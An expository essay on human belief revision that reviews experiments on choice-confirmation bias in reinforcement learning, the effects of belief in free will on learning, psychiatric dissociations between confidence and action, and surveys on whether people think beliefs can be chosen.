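Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, gave this game to two groups of twenty adults. Each person made 192 picks. In some pairs of symbols, both had equal odds; in others, one was better throughout; and in one pair per session, the odds swapped halfway through. The first group saw only the outcome of the symbol they picked, and learned more from wins than from losses.

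The second group also saw what the other symbol would have given them. They again learned more from good outcomes of the symbol they had picked, but they learned more from bad outcomes of the symbol they had rejected. In both cases they gave more weight to evidence that they had picked correctly, which suggests that the bias was not a general preference for good news. A model with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming ones explained their picks better than a model with four separate rates, after accounting for the models' complexity.

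Participants made every choice themselves in this study, so it could not show whether choosing made a difference. Valérian Chambon and colleagues tested this in 2020 by adding trials on which people had no choice. *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, by Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, lists 24, 24, 30 and 20 participants in the four experiments, with between 360 and 720 trials each. Three experiments mixed free trials with forced ones. In the fourth, people made some choices by pressing a button and others by not pressing it.

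According to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, people gave more weight to good outcomes only when they had chosen the option themselves. When the choice was imposed, they weighted good and bad outcomes equally. Chambon's group found the same bias whether people chose by pressing or by holding still, which suggests that the bias comes from deciding rather than moving.

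So people revised their expectations even when they hadn't made a choice, and they did so more even-handedly than when they had made one. If this carries over to medicine, a doctor who chose an antibiotic may give too much weight to the patients who recover on it, while a colleague who prescribes it because the hospital requires it may judge the drug more fairly.

### Learning from imposed options

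Sidarus and colleagues found that choice also affected how *much* people learned. Twenty participants pressed a key with their left or right hand. One key won 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and the odds swapped without warning. On some trials a two-headed arrow let them press either key, and on others an arrow showed which key they had to press. The odds were the same on both kinds of trial, and the researchers asked people to learn equally from both. Learning rates were still higher after free choices than after instructed ones.

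Learning rates were lowest when the instruction went against what participants had learned so far, perhaps because people find it distracting to obey an instruction they disagree with. But the rates were also lower than after free choices when the instruction was to press the key participants already thought was better. They were no slower to press it in that case, so extra mental effort probably doesn't explain the difference.

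The two sets of results are compatible. Chambon's group tested whether people weigh wins and losses equally, while Sidarus and colleagues compared free and instructed trials using a single learning rate for both wins and losses. People learned from imposed options in both sets of experiments.

Learning rates are inferred from behaviour, so they may not be a good measure of belief. In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) asked people directly. Their 36 participants learned how often different images paid out. They could choose between some of the images, while a computer selected others for them. They then rated each image's chance of a reward from 0 to 100. When the true chance rose by 10 points, their estimates rose by nearly the same amount for images they could choose (about 7.4 points) as for imposed ones (about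 7.5 points).

When both routes paid equally well, these people preferred the one that let them choose, taking it 68 per cent of the time. They liked the two routes equally only when the imposed image paid out about 88 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the best image they could choose. They gave up money for the chance to choose, but having a choice did not make their judgements of the odds more accurate.

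Older research suggested that some learning requires free choice, but later experiments did not support this. If each of two keys always produces its own tone, people come to associate each key with its tone. In *Instructed Task Demands and Utilization of Action Effect Anticipation*, people formed these associations when they chose which key to press, but showed no sign of them when a stimulus determined the key. In the later experiments of *Response selection difficulty modulates the behavioral impact of rapidly learnt action effects*, people learned which effects followed their actions even when cues on the screen fully determined their responses. The associations were about as strong in people who always had the cues as in people who had them only at the start.

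Choice also affects memory. Hackländer, Schlüter and Abel (2023), in *Drinking the waters of Lethe*, describe an experiment in which people opened one of two "screens" on a computer to reveal something to memorise. The same item appeared whichever screen they opened, yet they remembered it better if they had picked the screen themselves. According to *Autonomy in learning*, choosing helps memory less when people cannot predict what will follow. Choice probably helps memory partly because people pay more attention to the results of their own choices. *My choice, my actions* (2024) notes that freedom to choose between responses increases the brain's processing of both positive and negative feedback.

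### Whether the bias is real

Researchers have challenged the claim that people favour outcomes that confirm their choices, because different habits can produce the same choices. Someone who keeps choosing a losing symbol may be giving its losses too little weight, or she may tend to repeat her choices whatever the outcome, which psychologists call perseveration.

*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reanalysed nine experiments with 363 people, using a model that allowed for both confirmation bias and perseveration. The estimated confirmation bias shrank considerably, but it remained in most of the experiments and in the data as a whole.

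Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed that this kind of model can still indicate a bias where none exists. They simulated learners who weighed all outcomes evenly but tended to repeat their previous choices, then analysed the simulated choices as if they came from real people. The fitted model showed a bias in nearly every case. A better fitting method reduced the false bias, but it disappeared only with about 7,000 trials per person, and experiments of this kind usually have a few hundred.

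They therefore devised a stricter test. For each real participant, they simulated about a thousand unbiased learners who were just as prone to repeat their choices, and checked whether the real group's bias was larger than the false bias the simulations produced. Of ten published experiments, five passed on one measure of the bias and four on another. The experiment in which Palminteri and colleagues showed people both outcomes passed on both measures, and the one in which they showed only the chosen outcome failed on both. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues combined all ten experiments, they still found a bias.

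Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, raised another problem with the standard model, which gives each person fixed learning rates even though an ideal learner's rate should fall as she gathers evidence. Suppose she begins with no idea how often a symbol wins and updates by Bayes's theorem. The first outcome moves her estimate a third of the way towards what she saw, and the twenty-fourth moves it only a twenty-sixth of the way. By then a single loss has little effect, so she rarely switches. Fitting a model with fixed rates to her choices makes this steadiness look like a tendency to discount bad news about them. Godara simulated unbiased learners of this kind, and the standard analysis wrongly attributed a confirmation bias to them.

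Godara also reanalyzed Palminteri's data. The model with a confirmation bias matched people's choices more closely than the ideal learner did, but it has more adjustable parameters. After a penalty for the extra parameters, the ideal learner described most participants best. Godara does not conclude that people are ideal learners, partly because there is no agreed way to set the penalty, and suspects that many people combine a falling learning rate with some bias.

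A falling rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, people received feedback from sources that were reliable 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the time. Relative to how much they learned overall, they gave more weight to positive than to negative feedback at every level of reliability, and this bias was weakest for the fully reliable source. Ideal learners would have given more weight to negative feedback. But this result also depends on how one measures the bias, and the support for it was mixed.

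Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle more of this than further analysis of old data. It uses four symbols, two good and two bad, and one symbol in each pair gives more variable results. Someone who favours confirming outcomes should overrate the variable good symbol, because she usually picks it and gives extra weight to its best results. She should underrate the variable bad symbol, because she usually rejects it and gives extra weight to its worst results. A habit of repeating earlier choices would produce neither mistake.

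These problems could also affect the comparison between free and forced trials, because a tendency to repeat one's own choices might affect estimates from free trials more than estimates from forced ones, and so exaggerate the difference. The critics dispute how people weigh evidence, but none of them doubts that people learn from options they did not pick.

### Whether the bias helps

In Palminteri's experiments, the more biased people did as well as the others when the odds stayed the same. When the odds swapped, the more biased people were slower to give up the symbol that had been better and picked correctly less often, as one would expect of people who discount bad news about their own choices.

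Simulation results have often been more favourable to the bias. The ENS summary reports that simulated learners with the bias performed best on Chambon's tasks. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* explains how this could happen. Suppose that one option wins 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. A biased learner might overestimate the better option's rate at 70 per cent, but the wider perceived gap makes her less likely to pick the worse option through distraction or random error.

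The benefit of confirmation bias depends on how often the options pay off and whether learners can see one another's results. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) compared simulated learners whose learning rate was 0.15 for confirming outcomes and 0.05 for disconfirming ones with learners whose rate was always 0.1. When rewards were scarce, with options that won 30 and 10 per cent of the time, the biased learners earned more. When the options won 90 and 70 per cent of the time, a biased learner on its own earned less, presumably because even the worse option won often and the learner overrated those wins. Larger groups, whose members could see one another's results, did better with the bias than without it.

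Godara's point about falling learning rates applies here too. Most of these simulations compare a biased learner with an unbiased one whose learning rate never changes. This is a weak baseline, because new outcomes keep shifting the unbiased learner's estimates long after they should have stabilized. A bias may help mainly by compensating for this flaw.

Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, defend a different kind of bias, in where people look for evidence. They imagine someone who wants to know whether energy prices will rise and must choose a newspaper to read. If she has no opinion yet, a neutral newspaper minimises her chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. As she becomes more confident in one answer, the best choice moves towards newspapers that lean that way. The result relies on mathematics borrowed from quantum theory, in which different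 sources of evidence need not fit into a single set of joint probabilities, and it is unclear how often real newspapers are like this. In the model, only the reader's search is biased, because once she has picked a newspaper she updates on its contents by Bayes's rule, without favouring either answer.

None of these benefits makes people's beliefs about the odds more accurate. A learner who thinks that an option wins 70 per cent of the time when it really wins 60 per cent may earn more points, but her belief is less accurate. The experiments therefore suggest that choosing an option can make people revise their beliefs about it less accurately, even when it helps them earn more points.

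### Accepting a claim before rejecting it

People learn much of what they believe by reading or hearing it, and psychologists have also asked whether accepting such information is a separate step from understanding it, one that a person can withhold. Descartes thought it was, but Spinoza held that people accept an idea in the act of understanding it and that rejecting it takes a further act.

The American psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in 1990, in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*. They showed people statements about the meanings of supposed words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A monishna is a star". Each statement was followed by the word "true" or "false", and sometimes by a tone that people had to respond to at once. The interruption made people more likely to later remember false statements as true, but not true ones as false. Gilbert concluded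 that people accept a statement as they understand it and need a moment's attention to reject it.

In a second study, from 1993, people read reports of robberies in which false statements were printed in red. Those who were distracted while reading recommended about eleven years in prison when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about six when they made it sound milder. Without the distraction, the two figures were about a year apart.

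Later studies found that interruption does not have this effect with every kind of statement. In 2005, Uri Hasson and colleagues pointed out that a person who learns that a monishna is *not* a star has learned almost nothing, so there is little to remember. When they used statements whose falsity was informative, such as that someone does not own a television, interruption no longer made people take false statements for true. Tobias Richter and colleagues found in 2009 that people could reject claims such as "soft soap is edible" even when interrupted, because they already knew the claims were false. In 2022, Marion Vorms and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. Interrupted readers tended to remember plausible statements as true and implausible ones as false.

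These results count against the idea that everyone begins by believing whatever they read, but they do not support the view that readers first understand a claim and then choose whether to assent. A reader who rejects the claim that soap is edible while responding to a tone has no time to deliberate, and her verdict seems to come directly from what she knows. Where Gilbert was right, people accepted claims they had good reason to reject. Correcting this took attention, which people can direct at will, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it also required an undetermined choice.

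### When belief and action come apart

Psychiatric disorders provide some evidence that the ability to revise beliefs and the ability to act voluntarily can fail separately. If revising a belief were a kind of voluntary action, we would expect damage to one ability to affect the other.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often say they know the door is locked but go back to check it anyway. Matilde Vaghi and colleagues studied this gap between belief and action in 2017, in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*. Participants moved a bucket around the edge of a circle to catch particles that flew out from the centre. The particles landed scattered around one spot for a while, and then the spot suddenly changed. Before each particle, participants placed the bucket and rated their confidence that they would catch it.

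A good player moves the bucket a long way when the spot has changed and hardly at all when a particle has strayed. The patients' confidence changed much as it should have, falling after a real change and recovering as they gathered evidence. But they kept moving the bucket towards where the last particle had landed, even when they were confident that the bucket was already in the right place. The gap between confidence and action was wider in people with more severe symptoms.

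Later studies support part of this result. In 2022 Aleya Marzuki and colleagues found that adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder also moved the bucket too far after small misses, although their confidence ratings were similar to those of other adolescents. In a 2020 online study of 437 people, Tricia Seow and Claire Gillan also found that confidence and action were less closely linked in people with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms, but the same was true of people with several other kinds of symptom. They traced the weaker link to a general tendency towards compulsive behaviour. People with this tendency were overconfident and made less use of the evidence when rating their confidence. It is therefore fairly well established that people's actions can fail to follow their confidence in this task, but less certain that their confidence is sound.

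People with delusions show something closer to the opposite pattern. Todd Woodward, Steffen Moritz and their colleagues gave people short stories one sentence at a time and asked them to rate several explanations after each sentence. In one story, Jenny can't fall asleep, which might mean that she is nervous about an exam. Readers then learn that she can't wait for morning, and finally that she is wondering how many presents will be under the tree. Most people drop the exam explanation and conclude that it is Christmas Eve. People with schizophrenia, particularly those with active delusions, were slower to lower their ratings of explanations that later sentences had made unlikely. The stories had nothing to do with their delusions, so attachment to a delusion can't fully explain the difficulty.

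People with delusions can keep much of their capacity for voluntary action. A patient who believes that the nurses are poisoning him can refuse his meals, ask his sister to bring sealed food, write a careful letter of complaint, and adjust his plans when they go wrong. The separation between voluntary action and belief revision is not perfect, since some people with psychosis also feel that an outside force controls their movements, and many delusions weaken with treatment or time. But the ability to choose and carry out actions is plainly not enough for revising a belief on evidence, because the patient can even agree to have the hospital's soup tested and still not believe the result when the laboratory finds no poison.

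## Whether believing in free will affects how people learn

Even if people can learn from evidence without being free, they might have to believe they are free in order to learn. In that case, a doctor who had read a persuasive book against free will would be worse at changing her mind about a patient than a colleague who hadn't, whether or not the book was right. Philosophers have asked whether thinking something through commits a person to believing in her own freedom. Psychologists have tried to weaken people's belief in free will to see whether their behaviour changes.

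### What a deliberator has to believe

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that reason must regard itself as the author of its own principles, independently of outside influences. He thought that nobody could knowingly let something other than reason direct her judgements, because she would then attribute them to an impulse. A doctor who realises she is diagnosing a virus only because she wants to go to lunch no longer treats the diagnosis as her considered view. Kant extended the point to the will, holding that rational beings can act only under the idea of freedom. He did not offer this as a theoretical proof that they are free.

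The doctor's case doesn't obviously conflict with determinism. She rejects the diagnosis because hunger isn't evidence of a virus, not because her hunger had causes. She has no such reason to reject a belief caused by a positive test strip.

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), van Inwagen held that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something unless she believes that she can do it. In his example, a woman is in a room with two doors. She believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but she doesn't know which is which. She can decide which handle to try first, but she can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Since everybody deliberates, van Inwagen concluded that everybody believes in free will, and that philosophers who deny free will contradict themselves.

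Derk Pereboom, a free will sceptic, replied that a determinist can deliberate, because deliberation requires only that she be uncertain which option she will take and believe that her deliberation is effective. Believing it effective means believing that if she judged one option best, she would normally take it. Dana Nelkin similarly argued that a deliberator must see her deliberation as what makes the difference to what she does, but need not think it is undetermined.

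This account can explain the case of the two doors. The woman doesn't know which door she will leave by, and she doesn't believe that she would leave by the left door if she judged it best, because it may be locked. A determinist doctor wondering whether to order a swab doesn't know what she will decide either, but she does believe that she will order it if she decides to.

Van Inwagen could answer that the doctor also believes one of her options is closed, since the past and the laws of nature permit only one. But a locked door would stop the woman from doing what she decided to do, whereas the causes of the doctor's action work through the doctor's decision. The doctor can treat both options as open in the sense that matters to her planning, namely that what she does depends on what she decides.

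### From what to do to what is true

The case for a presupposition of freedom is weaker for weighing evidence than for choosing an action. In a close counterpart to van Inwagen's room, a doctor is about to read a strep test and knows from experience that a clear result will leave her unable to believe anything else. She therefore thinks that one of the two conclusions will be closed to her, though she doesn't yet know which. She still looks at the test strip, because she expects it to rule out one of the conclusions. She is trying to find out whether the patient has strep throat, not deciding which belief to allow herself.

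She may not even need to be uncertain about what she will conclude, whereas she would have nothing left to decide if she were already sure she would order a swab. A student working through a proof of Pythagoras's theorem can be sure from the start that she will accept it. She can still check every step and come to believe the theorem because of the proof, and not only because her teacher vouched for it.

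Pereboom's other condition does seem to apply to inquiry. Someone who investigates a question has to think that her conclusion will depend on what she finds. If the doctor believed a hypnotist had already made sure she would conclude it was strep, whatever the strip showed, she could not treat reading it as a way of making up her mind. But the belief she needs is about what she would conclude given different evidence, so it involves only the conditional sense of being able to do otherwise. A determinist can hold that belief, though someone who is fatalistic about her own opinions cannot.

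Lockie's claim that thinkers must presuppose freedom is therefore too strong if "freedom" has its strict sense. Even so, someone who stopped believing in free will might become careless or discouraged and learn less from her mistakes, though determinism would not justify this reaction.

### Slowing down after a mistake

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler introduced the usual way of testing this in 2008, as Tavernier, Wisniewski and Brass explain in *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games* (2023). Some participants read a passage from Francis Crick's *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994) arguing that free will does not exist, while a control group reads a passage from the same book that discusses consciousness without mentioning free will. The participants then do a task, and a questionnaire checks whether the passage changed their belief in free will.

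Davide Rigoni and colleagues used this method in *When errors do not matter* (2013). Participants pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a circle, ignoring which side of the screen it appeared on. People who press the wrong key usually respond more slowly to the next circle, and psychologists often interpret this slowing as a sign that the person has noticed the mistake and is taking more care. Participants did the task once, came back a week later, read one of the passages and did it again. Those who had read Crick's denial of free will slowed down less after mistakes than the control group did, and the change was larger in people whose belief in free will had fallen further. Rigoni's group concluded that doubting free will can impair how people adjust after an error.

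Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, tried to repeat the result with two groups of 200 students, after publicly registering their plan. They used the same task and passages, but ran the experiment online in a single session. The passage against free will again modestly lowered belief in it, to an average of 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.58 in the control group. But the two groups slowed down after mistakes by about the same amount. Before reading, participants took an average of 123 milliseconds longer after an error, and afterwards 78 milliseconds longer, and this change did not differ reliably between the groups. The data were about seven times as likely if the passage had no effect on slowing as if it had one.

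This falls a little short of the ten-to-one standard that Eben and colleagues had set themselves, and their experiment had a weakness. For technical reasons, they tested the whole control group first instead of assigning people at random, and the second group was already responding faster before it had read anything. But they compared each person's slowing with that person's own earlier performance, which should remove much of the problem. They also had far more participants than Rigoni's team, which seems to have had fewer than thirty people per group. Rigoni's follow-up had already failed to find the difference in slowing, though it found a weaker electrical brain response to errors. FORRT's *When errors do not matter*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed replications of the 2013 experiment and no successful ones, but both listings refer to the study by Eben and colleagues.

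Slowing down after an error is also a doubtful sign of learning. In the replication, people made mistakes on 7.7 per cent of trials that followed an error and on 5.1 per cent of trials that followed a correct response. If they were slowing down to be careful, they still made more mistakes. The surprise of getting one wrong may have distracted them.

*Automatic or controlled* (Katzir and Genschow, 2022) used a stronger method of changing beliefs and a more demanding task. Its 204 participants read a short text for or against free will and then considered ten statements, such as "I demonstrate my free will every day when I make decisions". One group used examples from their own lives to explain why some of the statements were true, and the other group did the same to explain why some were false. This moved the two groups' beliefs much further apart, to averages of 4.65 and 3.79 on the seven-point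 scale.

Participants then sorted coloured shapes by a rule that changed on every trial. An icon showed which feature to respond to, such as colour on one trial and position on the next. Katzir and Genschow measured how much the irrelevant features slowed people down and how strongly people suppressed rules they no longer needed. They found strong evidence that the groups did not differ in how much irrelevant features slowed them down, or on one measure of suppression. The results for a second measure of suppression also suggested no difference but were inconclusive. The researchers excluded well over half of the people who finished the experiment, mainly because of poor connections and too few usable trials, but including everyone gave essentially the same results.

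Controlling one's attention can help in revising a belief, since people sometimes need it to reject a false claim they have just read. But these results are only indirect evidence about how people learn, because a person could sort shapes well and still refuse to learn from a medical trial.

### Guilt and might-have-beens

Stillman and Baumeister (2010), in *Guilty, free, and wise*, came closer to the question. They argued that guilt can help people learn from a mistake and behave better in future, and reported three studies in which people they had led to disbelieve in free will learned less from emotional experiences. To measure learning, they asked participants in the first study to rate how much they had learned, and had independent judges evaluate the lessons in the second. In the third, they made participants feel guilty about harming the environment and recorded whether they joined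 a campus recycling programme.

These measures mix learning with other things, such as motivation, that can change without it. A student may revise her belief on good evidence, realising that she has been wasteful, but not care enough to sign up for the recycling programme. Another may sign up to relieve an unpleasant feeling without learning anything about waste. People's ratings of their own learning are also a poor guide to whether their beliefs have become more accurate. The judges' evaluations are the most relevant of the three measures, but a lesson can sound wise and still be the wrong one to draw from what happened.

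Jessica Alquist and colleagues suggested in 2015 how disbelief in free will might interfere with learning. In two experiments, weakening people's belief made them think less about how events could have turned out differently. Such thoughts can help people learn from mistakes. A doctor who missed a case of strep throat may think, "If I had taken a swab, I would have caught it", and take one next time.

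A determinist has no reason to give up this thought, since it involves only the conditional sense of being able to do otherwise. If reading arguments against free will does discourage people from thinking this way, they are drawing a conclusion that determinism does not support, perhaps because they confuse determinism with fatalism.

In their 2012 review, *Believing versus disbelieving in free will*, Roy Baumeister and Lauren Brewer listed learning less from one's misdeeds among the effects that disbelief in free will had been shown to cause. That was premature, because few experiments had tested it.

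Newer experiments suggest that people can feel less guilty and still hold themselves responsible. In Rationale's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (2026), one of the researchers describes asking 260 people to write about a time they had hurt someone. Those who then read arguments against free will forgave themselves more than those who read arguments for it, but they still agreed that they were at fault and that people should try to avoid causing harm. In a second experiment, 262 people wrote about someone who had hurt them, and reading arguments against free will made people more forgiving and less hateful.

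If people learn from guilt because they recognise that they did something wrong, these results are reassuring, since people still recognised it. If they learn because guilt is painful, they may learn less when they forgive themselves. According to the article, too much self-forgiveness could weaken the motivation to change. The experiments measured forgiveness and blame, not whether anyone behaved better afterwards. Because they compared arguments against free will with arguments for it, it is also unclear how much each set contributed to the difference.

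### The experiments taken together

In 2022 Oliver Genschow, Emiel Cracco and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. It covered 145 experiments that tried to change people's belief in free will, 95 of them unpublished. Including unpublished work matters because researchers and journals tend not to publish experiments that find no effect, so published work alone can make an effect look larger and more certain than it is.

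The texts, statements and videos lowered people's stated belief in free will by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary). A typical participant who had read or watched something against free will therefore believed in it less than about 61 per cent of the comparison group did. The effect was 0.38 when researchers measured belief straight away and 0.21 when they measured it after another task, so it probably fades within a single session.

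Genschow's group found no convincing evidence that these changes affected anything else. Antisocial behaviour seemed at first to increase, but most of the effect came from small studies, and it disappeared when the researchers corrected for this. They also found no reliable effect on cheating, conformity or punishment.

They also looked at 49 statistically significant results on all sorts of subjects. When an effect is real, many of the results should be far stronger than the minimum for significance. These results were spread almost evenly from barely significant to strong, as one would expect if most were flukes. In most versions of the analysis, removing the strongest result eliminated the evidence for any effect.

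The 49 experiments in the meta-analysis included two of Stillman and Baumeister's and both of Alquist's, but too few tested learning or imagining alternatives to calculate a separate average for either. The meta-analysis therefore gives a general reason to distrust small studies in this field, but it does not show that disbelief in free will has no effect on learning. Genschow and colleagues warn that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none.

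The meta-analysis also found that arguments against free will slightly increase belief in fate. Even if an experiment did find that people learned less after reading such arguments, the cause might be belief in fate rather than doubt about free will. Unlike a determinist, a fatalist has a reason to stop looking for lessons in her mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a text that persuades people of determinism while explaining that their efforts still make a difference.

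### What a brief change of opinion can show

In the experiment by Eben and colleagues, the group that spent a few minutes reading Crick's passage against free will still leaned towards believing in it. Their average was slightly above 4, the neutral point of the scale. The experiment therefore compared people with slightly different levels of belief rather than believers with unbelievers.

Some participants may not have changed their minds at all. Tavernier and colleagues doubt that a short text could overturn beliefs acquired over a lifetime, and suspect that some participants give the answers they think the researchers want. They therefore tried to give people an experience of lacking control. In their video game, participants drove a car and collected packages at forks in the road. Some could choose which package to pick up, some ran into invisible walls that left them only one, and some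 had a car that followed a fixed path whatever they pressed.

Players with less control felt less responsible for what they did, and in the first study they were also less inclined to say that the planet's inhabitants had free will. In the second study, however, the game did not change what people believed about free will in general. That seems sensible, since having faulty controls in a game about an imaginary planet is weak evidence about human beings.

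Any effect on learning is also hard to detect because the experiments change belief only slightly. Suppose that believing in free will does help, and that people whose belief is one standard deviation weaker learn 0.2 of a standard deviation less. A passage that weakens belief by 0.29 of a standard deviation should then reduce learning by only about 0.06 (0.29 × 0.2). A simple comparison of two groups would need roughly 4,700 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. If the link were 0.5 instead of 0.2, each group would still need about 750 people. None of the experiments on errors or mental control had close to that many people, so their failure to find a difference is compatible with a real but modest benefit.

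The same reasoning also casts doubt on the earlier positive findings. An experiment with fewer than thirty people per group is unlikely to detect a small effect from a slight change in belief, and when such an experiment reports a clear difference, chance is a plausible explanation.

The experiments make it unlikely that ordinary self-correction collapses as soon as people begin to doubt free will. Participants who had just read that science had disproved free will still noticed coloured circles, followed new rules and answered questions about what they had read. But a lifelong sceptic might differ from someone who has doubted free will for ten minutes, either because she has become resigned or because she has had years to work out that her efforts still matter.

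A more direct test would have people estimate something. Researchers could, for example, have participants read one of Crick's passages and then play the game with two symbols, and measure how far each win or loss moves their estimates. The estimates should become less accurate if disbelief in free will impairs belief revision, but not if it only makes people less eager to act on what they know.

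Researchers cannot randomly assign people to believe in free will for decades, so they study long-held beliefs by comparing people who already differ in them. Katzir and Genschow cite studies in which people who believed more strongly in free will did better at work and academically. But they also cite evidence that succeeding or failing at self-control changes how much people believe in free will. A student who studies hard and passes her exams may become more confident that her life is up to her, in which case her belief would be a result of her success rather than its cause.

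## Surveys of what people think about choosing beliefs

In a series of online experiments reported in *Choosing and Refusing*, Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018) tested whether people resist the idea of believing at will, and most participants did not. Philosophers who deny that people can believe at will often say that the idea makes no sense to anyone who knows what a belief is. Jonathan Bennett called it "chokingly unswallowable". If he was right, people who have never studied philosophy should resist it too.

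### The governor's chief of staff

In one story, a governor tells his staff that anyone who wants to keep working for him must believe that a bill will pass. His chief of staff, Mrs Platters, wants to stay, so she thinks to herself that she chooses to believe it. Participants then rated two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was that Mrs Platters *can* choose to believe that the bill will pass, and agreement with it averaged 5.58. Other participants read versions in which the governor demanded another mental state, such as wanting the bill to pass, intending it or knowing it. Participants thought belief was the easiest of the ten states to choose.

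They were less sure that her choice had worked. Average agreement with the second statement, that she now believed the bill would pass because she had chosen to, was not reliably above 4, the neutral point. In another version, Mrs Platters hears on the radio that people are more satisfied with life if they believe that humans will soon discover intelligent aliens, and she chooses to believe that this discovery is coming. This time agreement averaged 6.0 for the first statement and 4.97 for the second.

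In another story, Malcolm has planned a party in the park and checks the forecast. Participants who read that the chance of rain was 5 per cent and that Malcolm chose to believe it would rain mostly agreed that he believed it (5.63). Those who read that the chance was 95 per cent and that he refused to believe it would rain mostly disagreed that he believed it (2.54). Malcolm's stated choice affected participants' answers far more than the forecast did.

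This apparently strong support for voluntarism is hard to interpret because the story varied Malcolm's temperament along with his choice. He was "very pessimistic" when he chose to believe in rain and "very optimistic" when he refused. A pessimist may well expect rain on a 5 per cent forecast without choosing to, so participants could have been judging his temperament. They were also less willing to accept that he could reject the evidence of his own eyes. When he saw what looked like raindrops on the window sill and refused to believe that it was raining, the average was 3.94, almost exactly neutral.

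William Alston would say that Mrs Platters and Malcolm merely *accept* these claims. Turri and colleagues tested this with a story about Eric, who hears a stirring speech and immediately chooses to believe that "we can do the impossible". Participants could tick as many descriptions of him as they liked. Of 60 people, 57 ticked "believes" and only 22 ticked "accepts". Even when Eric said that he chose to *accept* the claim, 41 of 61 ticked "believes". So participants were not ticking "believes" merely for lack of a better option. But "we can do the impossible" is a slogan, so it is hard to know what someone who believes it expects to happen, and about half of the participants also ticked "imagines".

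Turri and colleagues concluded that if people readily describe beliefs as chosen, the concept of belief must allow it. They reasoned that people are good at working out what others believe, and would not be if they were deeply confused about what belief is. They also concluded that people probably do sometimes choose their beliefs, since everyday psychology is fairly accurate.

The first conclusion is better supported, though it depends on what participants meant by "choose". A survey can't establish the second, because people can be good at predicting one another without knowing how minds work. To find out whether anyone can believe something just by deciding to, researchers would have to study people trying to do so instead of asking participants to read about Mrs Platters.

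### What people mean by a chosen belief

Nikolaj Nottelmann, Anthony Booth and Rune Lomholt challenged the first conclusion in 2023. Philosophers who argue about believing at will mostly mean direct control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nottelmann's group found that people also tend to call a belief "chosen" when the believer plainly acquired it by indirect means. People talk about other things this way too, and might say that a man who drank too much chose his hangover, even though he could not have produced it just by deciding to have one.

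Nottelmann and his colleagues also predicted that people would be more willing to say that someone chose something if they held that person responsible for it, and their results confirmed this for both beliefs and other things. So when people say "she chose to believe him", they may mean little more than that they hold her responsible for believing him.

Some earlier results point the same way. Mrs Platters cannot make herself *know* that a bill will pass, since that depends on the legislature. Yet when 70 per cent of legislators in the story supported the bill, participants leaned towards agreeing that she could choose to know it would pass. Turri's explanation is that she has everything knowledge requires except the belief, which she could add by choosing to believe. That is possible, but 70 per cent support is weak grounds for knowledge, and a simpler explanation is that participants used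 "can choose to" loosely.

Turri's group had partly anticipated the objection by asking whether Eric *immediately* believed that he could do something impossible, and agreement averaged 5.74. But a belief can form immediately without the believer having direct control over it. The speech "deeply impresses" Eric, and a speech like that can change someone's mind immediately.

Nottelmann's group concluded that surveys cannot show whether ordinary people are committed to voluntarism, because the dispute depends on a technical distinction that most people have never needed. This seems too pessimistic, because a story can spell out the distinction without naming it, for example by describing exactly what a character does to change her mind. Some later experiments used stories that did this.

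### Other people's beliefs and one's own

Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin studied how much control people think others have over all kinds of mental states. In *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States*, they reported that people credit others with at least moderate control over many of them. Their larger set of studies, *Lay beliefs about the controllability of everyday mental states* (2019), used everyday situations. In one, Katy has just struggled through a chemistry exam. Depending on the version, she shivers in the cold, feels angry with her professor, believes that he deserves a poor evaluation, or fills one out.

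In three studies, people rated others' beliefs as more controllable than not. They usually considered beliefs more controllable than emotions but less controllable than deliberate actions. In one of these studies, participants recalled a belief they had found objectionable in someone close to them. The more control they thought the person had over the belief, the more they blamed the person, though the link was modest.

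In a further study, people gave higher ratings when asked whether a character had chosen a belief than when asked whether the character could choose to stop having it. The difference was about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Cusimano and Goodwin had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. But it fits Nottelmann's suggestion that calling a belief "chosen" does not imply that the believer could drop it at will.

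In *People judge others to have more voluntary control over beliefs*, Cusimano and Goodwin (2020) compared how much control people think they have over their own beliefs with how much they think others have. Some participants judged whether another person who thought that human activity was warming the climate could choose to believe that it wasn't, and others judged whether they themselves could. Across seven studies with more than 3,500 participants, people attributed more control to others than to themselves. The gap appeared whether the other person agreed or disagreed with them, and whether that person was a stranger, a best friend or a romantic partner. A desire to look good did not seem to explain the gap.

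Participants' written explanations suggest why people think others have more control over their beliefs than they themselves do. The supplement *People believe that others have more voluntary control over their beliefs* gives instructions for sorting these explanations into remarks about beliefs in general and remarks about the evidence for the belief in question. People mentioned the evidence more often when judging themselves and made general remarks more often when judging others. Dolan (2020) quotes one such general remark, "Anyone can choose to believe anything", in *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs*.

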